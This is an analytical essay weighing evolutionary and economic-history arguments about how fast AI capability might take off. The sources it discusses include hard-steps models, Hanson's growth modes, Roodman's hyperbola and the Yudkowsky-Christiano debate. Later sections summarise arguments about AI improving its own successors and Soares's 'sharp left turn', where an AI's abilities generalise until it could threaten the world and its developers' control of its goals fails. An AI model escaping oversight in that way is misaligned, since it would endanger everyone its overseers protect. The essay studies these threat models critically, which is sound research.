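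Only part of that pessimism comes from the fossil dates. They are strong evidence against very short expected times, because a step that normally takes a million years is very unlikely to have taken a billion. But they can't distinguish an expected time of 100 billion years from one of 100 million billion, because in both cases the observers would see the step finish before their planet died. Once the dates have ruled out most of the fast ranges, the remaining probability is spread over ten slower ones, most of which are far longer than a planet's lifetime.

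The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit. In the three-step version, a maximum expected time of about 6 billion years would give a 50% probability that planets like Earth have a better than 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such limits unreasonable, because some steps may have needed a rare combination of changes. If a step needed 100 independent changes to come out right together, each with a 50% chance, only about one attempt in 10³⁰ would succeed. That is a fair reason to take extreme difficulty seriously, but nobody knows whether any real transition worked that way. The timing calculation is good evidence that the steps weren't quick under constant conditions, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure.

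### Were the steps really unique?

Mills and colleagues reject the premise that some evolutionary steps were hard. Researchers usually treat a step as hard because it seems to have happened only once, but the paper describes several ways an easy step could look unique.

Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. Plants and algae get their photosynthetic structures from a bacterium that an ancestral cell absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired a similar structure 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, paleontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

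The first lineage to make a transition may also have prevented others from making it, by filling the available niches or destroying the conditions that had made it possible. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to begin, and photosynthesizing organisms later added oxygen to the air. A second origin of life would now be very unlikely, even if the first had been easy.

The origin of animals is the weakest example of a unique transition. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, and Mills and colleagues count at least four other living groups with comparably complex bodies. Only animals combine such bodies with cells that can swallow other cells, so whether their origin was unique depends on how narrowly one describes it.

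If the steps were easy, something else must explain why they took so long. Mills and colleagues propose that each had to wait for a suitable environment, and their main example is oxygen:

| Step | Oxygen needed (% of today's level) | Available from (million years ago) | Earliest good fossils (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4 | About 2,200–2,400 | 1,650 |
| Animals | 0.1–1, disputed | Disputed | About 570 |
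| *Homo sapiens* | 53–59 | 400–420 | 0.3 |

On these figures, the air has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% of Earth's history. If so, Carter's coincidence has a simpler explanation, which is that humans could not have lived on a young Earth.

But oxygen sets only the earliest possible date. The oldest known fossils of complex cells date from more than 500 million years after there was enough oxygen for them, although the cells may have existed well before then. Humans came 400 million years after the air became breathable. That delay is consistent with either an easy process that takes a few hundred million years or a single hard step. If the window for a single hard step runs from 400 million years ago to a billion years from now, the step would on average happen 300 million years in the future, so it isn't surprising that it has already happened.

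Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps. Mills and colleagues suggest that photosynthesizing bacteria may have been unable to appear until the oceans cooled below about 70°C, but many climate modelers think the oceans were already much cooler.

### Replies from the hard-steps side

The main replies were written before Mills and colleagues' paper, in response to earlier versions of the same objections. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued in 1986 that a trait built from many genes is unlikely to disappear without leaving traces in later generations. Their argument applies only if the lineage survived after losing the trait, and the whole lineage may instead have died out, as *Paulinella* could have done.

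Carter answers the oxygen objection by arguing that the rise of oxygen itself depended on evolutionary steps. Photosynthesizing bacteria produced the oxygen, and he follows the paleobiologist William Schopf in suggesting that sex led to more varied organisms, whose remains locked more carbon underground and so left more oxygen in the air. If those steps were hard, then oxygen rose late because they happened late. Mills and colleagues accept that their account requires photosynthesis to be easy and the later rise of oxygen to be likely, and they don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

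Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection. They assumed that land vertebrates could not originate until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared. Fast steps became more plausible, but they still put more than 60% probability on the chance of intelligence being below 1 in 10¹². As before, the wide starting range allows such extreme values. The result shows that a late oxygen supply doesn't prove the later steps were easy, but it doesn't show that they were hard.

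They also argue that a rival theory has to explain several long waits, and that a theory with a separate environmental cause for each could fit almost any history. This is the best point in the model's favor. The two sides make different predictions. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets, while under the hard-steps model they should be rare if photosynthesis was a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarf stars are poor places for complex life. Those stars last about a trillion years, so if their planets were as suitable as Earth, nearly all observers should live on them.

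Mills and colleagues' account is the closer of the two to Kurzweil's idea of feedback, since living things changed the planet in ways that made new kinds of life possible. But in their account, geology and chemistry determined much of the timing. The account doesn't require the intervals between transitions to keep getting shorter, and AI research isn't subject to the ocean chemistry that affected evolution.

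### How a selection effect can look like acceleration

Hard steps can produce a speed-up if catastrophes can undo earlier steps, a possibility that Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add to Carter's model. A lineage in a vulnerable state has to take the next step before a catastrophe sets it back. If catastrophes would undo that state about every 100 million years, the lineages that get through will mostly have taken the next step within roughly that time, however hard it was.

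Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall then assume that complex life is more fragile than simple life. A disaster that wipes out every large-brained animal might spare other land vertebrates, and one that kills all land vertebrates might spare life in the sea. In one version with six steps, the catastrophe rate triples at each of the last two vulnerable stages. The steps then come closer together toward the present, although none has become easier. They suggest that this could explain why so much complexity appeared in the last 15% of life's history.

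The model shows that even a real acceleration among our ancestors could be a poor guide to the future, although it doesn't show that evolution happened as modelled. The effect applies only to steps that had to happen before anyone could look back on them. People would exist to notice the rapid series of past steps whether or not another was coming, so the series is no reason to expect the next one soon.

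### What other lineages can reveal

The same bias limits what we can learn from human ancestry about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Every observer would find an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the first cells, whether intelligence arose on one habitable planet in ten or on one in 10²⁰, as long as there were enough planets for it to arise somewhere. The existence of our own line is therefore no evidence for either rate over the other. The timing of the evolutionary steps helps a little, because very easy steps should have finished early, but it can't distinguish hard steps from far harder ones.

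Some philosophers would dispute this. Under the "self-indication assumption", a person should favor theories on which more observers exist, and so should expect intelligence to be common. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that this assumption would overturn their result, but they are reluctant to adopt it because it also favors any far-fetched theory that includes enough observers.

*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) explains that this selection effect weakens the argument that engineers should be able to produce human minds because blind evolution did. Evolution may have succeeded only after failing on an enormous number of other planets. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at abilities that evolved in animals outside our own ancestry. People could exist without clever crows or octopuses, so our existence doesn't guarantee that we would find them.

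A second case on the same planet can be strong evidence that an ability is easy to evolve. If the ability's expected time to evolve is 1 trillion years, the chance of another lineage evolving it within 500 million years is about 0.05%. If the expected time is 500 million years, the chance is 63%. Finding a second case would therefore favor the shorter expected time by a likelihood ratio of more than 1,200 to 1.

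That calculation assumes the two cases are independent. Crows and apes inherited a brain from a common ancestor, so they show only that evolving flexible problem-solving from that ancestor wasn't extremely hard. The octopus is better evidence because its brain evolved separately. Together with the repeated enlargement of brains in mammals and birds, it makes an extremely hard step between simple animals and clever ones unlikely.

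Convergence among animals can't show how likely an evolutionary step was if it happened before their common ancestor or only in our own branch. The origin of life and of complex cells could still have been almost impossibly rare, because every animal inherited both. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, with our species driving the others to extinction. But Neanderthals would hardly count as an independent case, because they shared a large-brained ancestor with us less than a million years ago. No other lineage is known to have evolved open-ended cumulative culture or a language like ours, so comparisons with other animals don't show how hard those last steps were.

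## Do biology and economic growth form one accelerating series?

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* bases its forecast on the jumps between eras of steady growth, so the forecast doesn't require evolution itself to have sped up. But it depends on whether animal brains and human economies belong in one series, and on how much we can infer about a fourth jump from three.

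### Hanson's growth modes

For the human eras, Hanson uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back to 2 million BC. Most come from the economist Bradford DeLong, who estimated early output from population because most people then lived close to subsistence. Hanson fits three exponential curves to these estimates and adds growth in the size of the largest animal brains as an earlier era. For each era, the last column gives the previous doubling time divided by the new one.

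| What grows | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

Hanson assumes that the next jump will resemble one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each speed-up gives a doubling time of 2.2, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He calculates that if such an era began in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous 2 million years.

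In his account, most innovations are too small to change the growth rate of the whole economy. Very rarely, a small sector that grows faster than the rest becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate. For example, the number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took around a century to double. A new growth mode may also need an economy above a certain size, which would explain why it didn't start sooner.

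Hanson therefore estimates the date of the next jump by counting doublings of output. Output doubled 8.9 times during the foraging era, 7.6 times during the farming era, and more than 9.2 times during the industrial era by 2000, when he was writing. If the industrial era lasted as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next jump should have come in 1996 or 1976, respectively. The brain era lasted 16 doublings, which would put the jump in 2072. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075 from the economic eras and 2120 from the brain era.

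Hanson's 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, says that a 60- to 250-fold speed-up would cut the world economy's doubling time, then about 15 years, to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The printed range fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years. In a later post, *AI Risk Again*, Hanson expects doublings "every few months or faster" at some point in the next few centuries, which is closer to the range calculated from 15 years.

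### Does the brain series belong?

Hanson includes brain growth in the series because a human-like economy couldn't start until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. He acknowledges that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product, and in the 2008 essay he calls the earlier eras "very speculative".

His reason explains why brains came before economies, but it doesn't make a doubling of brain size the same as a doubling of output. If an animal's abilities rose with the square of its brain size, they would double every 17 million years, and the first jump would be 76-fold. If they rose with the square root, the jump would be 304-fold.

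The series also switches from the largest brain in any species to the total output of one species. Farming started as a small, fast-growing activity among foragers, and industry started the same way among farmers, but the human economy did not begin like this within the lineages with the largest brains, those of whales and elephants. The growth in maximum brain size may also have been a passive trend, in which case it had no driving force that could have carried over to the economy.

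The brains of our own ancestors seem at least as relevant. On the line Gingerich fitted to hominin skulls, brain size doubled every 1.7 million years. Adding this growth to the series splits Hanson's first jump into a 20-fold jump and an 8-fold one. If the next jump were between 8-fold and 20-fold, the economy would double every four to ten months. But hominin brains grew during the foraging era, so their growth doesn't form a separate earlier era either.

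Dropping brains leaves estimates of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, so the forecast speed hardly changes, but the forecast becomes much more uncertain. Suppose the jumps are independent draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With all three jumps, the 95% range for the next doubling time is about 3 days to 8 weeks. With only the two economic jumps, it is under an hour to 12 years, which includes the possibility of slower growth. Neither end of that range is plausible, but its width shows how little two jumps can establish.

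### The choice of curve

The 6.3-year doubling time comes from the way Hanson joins his curves. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, he combines them as:

total = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is ordinary addition. A large value of a makes the switch between modes sudden, and a value close to 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the move to farming and 0.094 for the move to industry. The move to industry is so slow that industry doesn't overtake the older mode until 2020, and growth keeps speeding up afterwards.

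He also tried simply adding exponentials. This needed a fourth human mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret and which seems to be there only to smooth the transition. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the version he prefers. The forecasts are much further apart:

| Version | Doubling time of the next mode |
|---|---|
| Three human modes, adjustable transitions | 1.3, 2.2 or 2.3 weeks |
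| Four human modes, added together | About 3 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |

Hanson tested both versions using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition around 2060.

Growth since 2000 is a second test of Hanson's preferred formula. When the old and new modes are equal, as they should be in 2020, the formula gives the average of their growth rates, which is about 5.5% a year, or a doubling time of 12.5 years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, so the economy grew more slowly than the formula implies. The four-mode version, with its 15-year doubling time, is closer, but a forecaster who prefers it has to accept a much wider range for the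 next mode.

Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* uses the same three human eras and leaves out brains. It describes annual growth as less than a hundredth of a percent in the first era, a fraction of a percent in the second, and single digits in the third, and infers that a fourth would bring double-digit growth and a doubling time of years. That is more believable than a doubling time of two weeks, but it doesn't follow from the historical ratios. Even a 60-fold speedup from a 15-year doubling time would mean doubling every three months.

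### Smooth acceleration instead of steps

The main alternative is that human growth sped up smoothly. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, an exact date they meant mostly as a joke.

The economist Michael Kremer gave this pattern an explanation in 1993. As Sandberg summarizes it, more people produce more inventions, new technology builds on old, and better technology lets the world support more people. With L as population, L′ its rate of growth and c a constant:

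L′ = cL²

This is hyperbolic growth, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

Hanson fit a hyperbola to his data. The curve reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, far larger than that of his models. The comparison somewhat favors his models because they have more adjustable constants.

A single smooth hyperbola can't include Hanson's brain series, though. On a hyperbola of this kind, the doubling time is half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. If the curve reaches infinity around now, brain size should have doubled every 275 million years at the start of the series and every million years at its end. Hanson estimates a constant doubling time of 34 million years.

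Roodman's model, the most careful version of the smooth account, leaves out biology. It starts in 10,000 BC, partly because earlier data are so uncertain and partly because he thinks growth worked differently before language. Before language, a better handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants.

His model lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks whose effects carry forward. In one simulated history, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When the simulations start in 10,000 BC, the median date for infinite output is 1527. When they start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range allows for chance and for errors in the fitted constants, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

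Roodman tested the model's form by fitting the model to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while the four data points since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. We would expect this pattern if growth jumped to a new rate around the Industrial Revolution and then leveled off, so it supports Hanson's account for that transition. It also shows that the 2047 date deserves much less confidence than its narrow range implies.

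The economic reasoning behind the smooth account doesn't depend on that fit. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four inputs, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and people use them twice as well. Investing the same share of this larger output then triples each input, raising output ninefold to 36.

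When Roodman adds natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the boom ends in collapse. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth from AI rest on a "knife-edge" assumption. If the returns to accumulating more inputs diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase, output accelerates toward infinity. But Roodman finds explosion under a broad range of plausible assumptions, even when ideas get harder to find. Historical data would have to be very accurate to show whether returns diminish or increase.

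### The slowdown since about 1960

Von Foerster's hyperbola reached infinite population last month, but actual population had stopped following the curve long before. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Output growth slowed less, but AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that it also fell far behind the long-run trend over the last half-century.

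*1960* (Alexander, 2019) explains both slowdowns with Kremer's feedback. For most of history, extra wealth fed more people, some of whom invented things. In the twentieth century, people began having fewer children than they could afford. Wealth then went into machines such as tractors, and "tractors can't invent things". If AI systems can do research, money could again buy more inventors, and the acceleration could resume.

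This explanation is plausible, and it gives a specific cause for premise 2, a loop between wealth and research. Animals never had this loop, so the growth of brains over 500 million years is no evidence about how strong it would be with AI.

Steady growth is easier for Hanson to explain, because he expects it within each era. His 2008 essay cites figures showing roughly steady growth from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous changes in technology. But on his account, this steady growth can't be used to predict when the next jump will come.

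### How good are the early data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

An error in one population estimate can remove the acceleration. Kremer's series has about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table gives the doubling times these figures imply, and the doubling times if the population in AD 1 was really one and a half times as large.

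| Period | With 170 million in AD 1 | With 255 million in AD 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1,850 years | 1,670 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 1,130 years | 2,030 years |

With the larger figure, growth slows. An error of that size is quite possible. The historian Sean Manning, quoted in *Flipping the Narrative in 'Slouching Towards Utopia'* (2025), points out that scholars took decades to agree within a factor of two on the population of the Roman Empire under Augustus. They still disagree by a factor of five about the Americas in 1492. Manning also criticizes drawing exponential curves through such estimates. Good local records, such as England's, show population and wages rising and falling in cycles. Farming's 909-year doubling time may therefore be an average over many booms and collapses rather than a steady rate.

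In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the data from AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but argues that discarding them also removes some of the evidence against acceleration. He thinks a single process with random shocks is a simpler starting assumption than three separate exponentials, and that the exponentials are a poor fit to the better data since 1500. Hanson's adjustable transitions can improve that fit, but only by adding constants.

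Christiano is right that poor data can't refute smooth acceleration, but such data can't support it either. The hyperbola was impressive because it seemed to fit over thousands of years, and Garfinkel's criticism removes much of that appeal.

Hanson's jumps are less sensitive to errors in the data because they are so large. His foraging rate depends on only three population estimates: 10,000 people in 2 million BC, half a million in 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC. If the first figure were ten times too low, the doubling time between the first and last dates would be about 374,000 years instead of 224,000. The jumps on either side would still be large, at 91-fold and 411-fold. The small number of jumps is a separate problem that better population figures would not solve.

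Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a more modest argument that avoids most of these disputes. Growth has sped up greatly over history, and nobody fully understands why, so we should give some probability to its happening again. This argument doesn't depend on a hyperbola or a series of brains, but it can't be used to predict a doubling time.

### Moravec's comparison

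The roboticist Hans Moravec compared technology with biology more directly. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he estimates that computers' capacity to handle information has grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution. Computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s and every year by the late 1990s. His ratio therefore implies that nervous systems doubled their capacity every 10 to 20 million years, somewhat faster than Hanson's estimate for brain size.

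If computers gain capacity about 10 million times as fast as nervous systems did, an increase that took nervous systems 100 million years would take computers about 10 years. This assumes that both speeds are right and that computers keep up their pace.

The ratio can't predict when computers will match a brain, because that depends on how much more computing power they need. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates the human brain's power at about 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). A 1,000-MIPS computer in 1998 was 16.6 doublings short of that. Computers would close the gap in 2015 if their power doubled every year, in 2023 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2031 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s.

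That calculation doesn't use the ten million figure. If nervous systems had evolved ten times more slowly, the ratio would be 100 million and the dates would be the same. The ratio also compares average speeds, so it can't show whether computer progress is speeding up or about to stall, or how much intelligence a given amount of computing power will produce.

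## What does the step from apes to humans imply for AI takeoff?

Moravec could estimate when computers would match a brain's computing power, but not how much intelligence that computing power would produce. Yudkowsky looks for an answer in human ancestry. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated about 7 million years ago, yet only humans have reached the Moon. If such modest changes to the brain gave humans so much more power over the world, he argues, improvements to an AI could also greatly increase what it can do.

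This argument includes a claim about returns (how much ability each improvement brings) and a claim about suddenness. The fossils are much better evidence about returns than about suddenness.

### Returns on better brains

In many computing problems, each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing power as the last. If intelligence worked this way, AI progress would soon stall. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses hominins as a counterexample, because the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not require brains a hundred times larger. He thinks most of the improvement came from better brain organization, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly and could have produced a scaled-up ape brain much sooner if that had been enough.

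Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would have kept the energy savings and brains would have shrunk, but hominin brains grew. He infers that better organization made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that their total spending on it rises.

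This inference assumes that natural selection favored larger brains because of what they could do. In González-Forero's model, brains evolve to be larger without direct selection for brain size. If that is what happened, brain growth is weak evidence about the benefits of thinking.

The record of brain volume supports reasonably well the claim that later improvements did not take evolution longer than earlier ones. Average volume grew by about the same factor from *Homo ergaster* to the late Ice Age as it had from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster*, and did so in slightly less time. It then seems to have leveled off within *Homo sapiens*, and Yudkowsky allows that the returns on larger brains may have fallen in recent prehistory.

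A steady pace could still hide diminishing returns if selection for intelligence grew stronger, as it probably did once hominins competed mainly with their wits. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s in a population of N, then:

chance of spreading to everyone = 2s

generations needed = 2 ln N / s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do so, or 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. A mutation with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and needs 8,750 generations. If both kinds of mutation arise equally often, a tenth as many of the weaker ones will spread and each will raise fitness a tenth as much, so fitness will improve a hundredth as fast. Brain evolution would therefore have nearly stalled if the benefits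 of each improvement had dropped steeply.

But the formulas are about fitness, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness. For example, a slightly cleverer hominin might have won most of the mates. Yudkowsky acknowledges that sexual selection could have increased the fitness gains from intelligence, and an AI working on a scientific problem wouldn't get that extra benefit.

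He also argues that if returns had diminished strongly, other species would nearly have caught up with us, and none has. This argument is weaker, because *Homo sapiens* did have close rivals. Neanderthals, whose brains and tools were comparable to ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago. The gap between people and chimpanzees looks so wide partly because every species in between has died out.

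The hominin record is good evidence against the view that each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. It doesn't establish how large the returns were, because nobody has measured the intelligence of extinct hominins or the strength of selection for it.

### From returns to speed

Natural selection worked on hominin brains from outside, whereas an AI that does AI research can work on its own successors. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve. A simple model shows what difference it makes. Suppose intelligence depends on the total effort invested so far. New effort either arrives at a constant rate or in proportion to current intelligence:

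| How intelligence rises with total effort | Growth with constant effort | Growth when the AI supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of effort | Keeps slowing | Keeps slowing |
| Square root of effort | Keeps slowing | Linear |
| In proportion to effort | Linear | Exponential |
| Square of effort | Keeps speeding up | Infinite at a finite date |

With square-root returns, a hundred times the effort produces only ten times the intelligence, but an AI improving itself would still progress at a steady pace. In this model, doubling times shrink only if returns are better than proportional. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection got proportional or slightly better returns. But he says increasing selection for intelligence could explain any apparent speed-up, so we can't tell from the fossils which of the last two rows is right.

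Even if we knew which row was right, we would not know how fast an AI would improve. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. A reactor that reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons would have doubled its output every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

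The equivalent delay in AI is the time it takes to turn a better idea into a better system, which may involve experiments, a long training run or new chips. We can't estimate that delay from hominin evolution. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer quick improvements, such as better software or rented computers, over waiting for new chip factories. That is plausible, but it is a claim about computing, and the fossil record provides no evidence for it.

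He also predicted that a self-improving system would either stall without outside help or grow very fast, with few systems in between. The Claude models, which matched human researchers' decisions in 2025 and moderately outdid them in 2026, seem closer to the middle, but they aren't a clean test of his prediction because they have had a great deal of outside help.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano accepts that humans rapidly became far more powerful than other apes, but he thinks the reason was specific to evolution. In the central passage of *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), quoted in AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that chimpanzees don't live by technology, science or accumulated knowledge, so natural selection did little to make them good at these things. Some simple changes might have helped enormously, but natural selection doesn't favor a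 change because it will be useful to distant descendants. Accumulated knowledge also mainly benefits groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from teaching others.

These abilities could improve quickly once conditions began to reward them. AI developers, by contrast, have wanted useful systems all along. Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements while AI is still weak, so that its usefulness rises more smoothly than our ancestors' did.

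A smooth takeoff could still be very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano adds that the more plausible his explanation is, the less we can learn about intelligence from the ape–human case. Suppose the leap was certain if intelligence naturally comes in large jumps, and had a 50% chance otherwise because selection pressures changed. The leap would then be only 2-to-1 evidence for natural jumps. If the 50% were 10% instead, it would be 10-to-1 evidence.

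The archaeological record is compatible with his account. Brain size and toolmaking changed little for more than a million years after the first stone tools, and Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains was intermittent. But nobody has measured how strongly selection favored teaching or invention in early hominins, so the record can't confirm that a change in selection caused the leap.

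Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, not that it would develop smoothly. Human brains evolved while people were making handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. He concluded that a fairly small change to an ape brain must have brought abilities in many fields at once, whatever natural selection was favoring at the time. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of our brain design but nowhere near a tenth of our impact, whereas Christiano expects an AI slightly worse than a transformative one to have almost as large an effect.

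The first point is strong. Brains have not grown since the Ice Age, yet people have since learned to do an enormous number of new things, so the general ability must have existed long before anyone used it fully. But the same evidence weakens the second point. For most of the history of *Homo sapiens*, people with modern-sized brains had no farms or cities. Much of the difference in impact between people and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that accumulated later, so that difference doesn't measure the effect of the brain change alone.

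### Could developers overlook something simple?

Ngo questioned whether AI developers would find every simple and powerful improvement early. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all such changes to AI. If Christiano's argument requires both to be true, and they are independent, the argument has a 15% chance of succeeding.

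A comment on the essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps*, objects that the answer to the first question is obviously yes, because humans evolved. The chance would then be 30%, and the whole dispute would depend on the developers. This simplification is useful, but the human lineage had about 7 million years to change, so the changes may not have been simple.

In one of Ngo's explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, culture suddenly becomes useful once other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then lasts for 1/(1 − p) attempts at copying on average:

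| Chance of copying correctly | Average number of attempts before the skill is lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

The small step from 90% to 95% doubles the time someone has to improve the skill. A gradual rise in memory or attention could therefore have led to a much sharper rise in culture. If AI depends on several abilities that support each other in this way, developers could aim for usefulness at every stage and still get a sudden jump. Ngo gave this explanation 40%, slightly less than the 45% he gave to Christiano's, in which natural selection didn't favor cultural skills. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that those skills were too complex to evolve without better general abilities.

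AI researchers have also overlooked important ideas before. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach. Neural networks came to dominate image recognition only after one won the ImageNet contest in 2012. An idea discovered late may have a larger effect, because researchers can immediately run it on much more powerful computers. Ngo is unsure how often this happens, but thinks it has become more likely now that most new ideas are ways to use computing power.

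Neural networks support this worry only in part. Researchers neglected a powerful idea for decades, but the gains after 2012 came over many years, as companies built larger models and collected more data. The delay probably made the later progress faster without compressing it into a single jump.

Developers also don't design most of what a neural network learns. They choose the data and the training method, and an automatic process adjusts the network. Ngo argues that this process could produce abilities nobody aimed for, as natural selection did. He still moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, and thought it would be more useful to compare both men's views with the mainstream expectation of much slower change.

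### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave another version of the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI to eventually apply what it has learned far outside its training, and to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He also makes a claim separate from the one about speed, that developers' methods for controlling the AI's goals would stop working at that point.

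Soares argues that an AI wouldn't need special training for its most impressive feats, because people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. He also argues that it wouldn't need to redesign itself, because humans overtook the other animals without being able to rewire their own brains. He thinks a system can learn the same basic lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, so it can use them almost anywhere.

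He cites as evidence of suddenness that humans sharply outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they can carry. But people did not outfly birds until the last century or so, at least 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. The sharp rise in these abilities came from accumulated science and industry. It shows what a general-purpose mind can eventually achieve, but not that its abilities arrive all at once.

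### Pope's answer

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human takeoff happened because culture removed a bottleneck, and that AI training has no similar bottleneck. Pope explains that an animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and these change very slowly. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned.

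He estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn entered the culture, he estimates, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The figure is very rough, since a brain update and a generation of natural selection aren't equal units of progress. But even if it were a million times too high, culture would still be over 1,000 times as fast as natural selection.

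AI developers usually use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than putting nearly all of it into systems that they then delete without keeping the results. They also give that model a vast stock of human knowledge from the start. Pope concludes that they have already made the change that caused the human takeoff.

Each new AI model still starts training from scratch, which wastes some of the effort spent on earlier models. Pope thinks recovering that effort would help only a little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would add only about 11% to the newest one's total. Even if each used only twice as much, they would at most double it, which is far less than a 100,000-fold speed-up.

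The tool record partly supports Pope. Cumulative culture seems to have become important around 600,000 years ago, and the fastest technological progress came long after that, without an increase in brain size. But his mechanism predicts a much more abrupt change than archaeologists find. In Perreault's comparison, technology changed several times as much as animal bodies over 1,000 years, far less than 100,000 times as much. This may be because early culture preserved very little of what people learned, or because people spent most of their time learning things their parents already knew.

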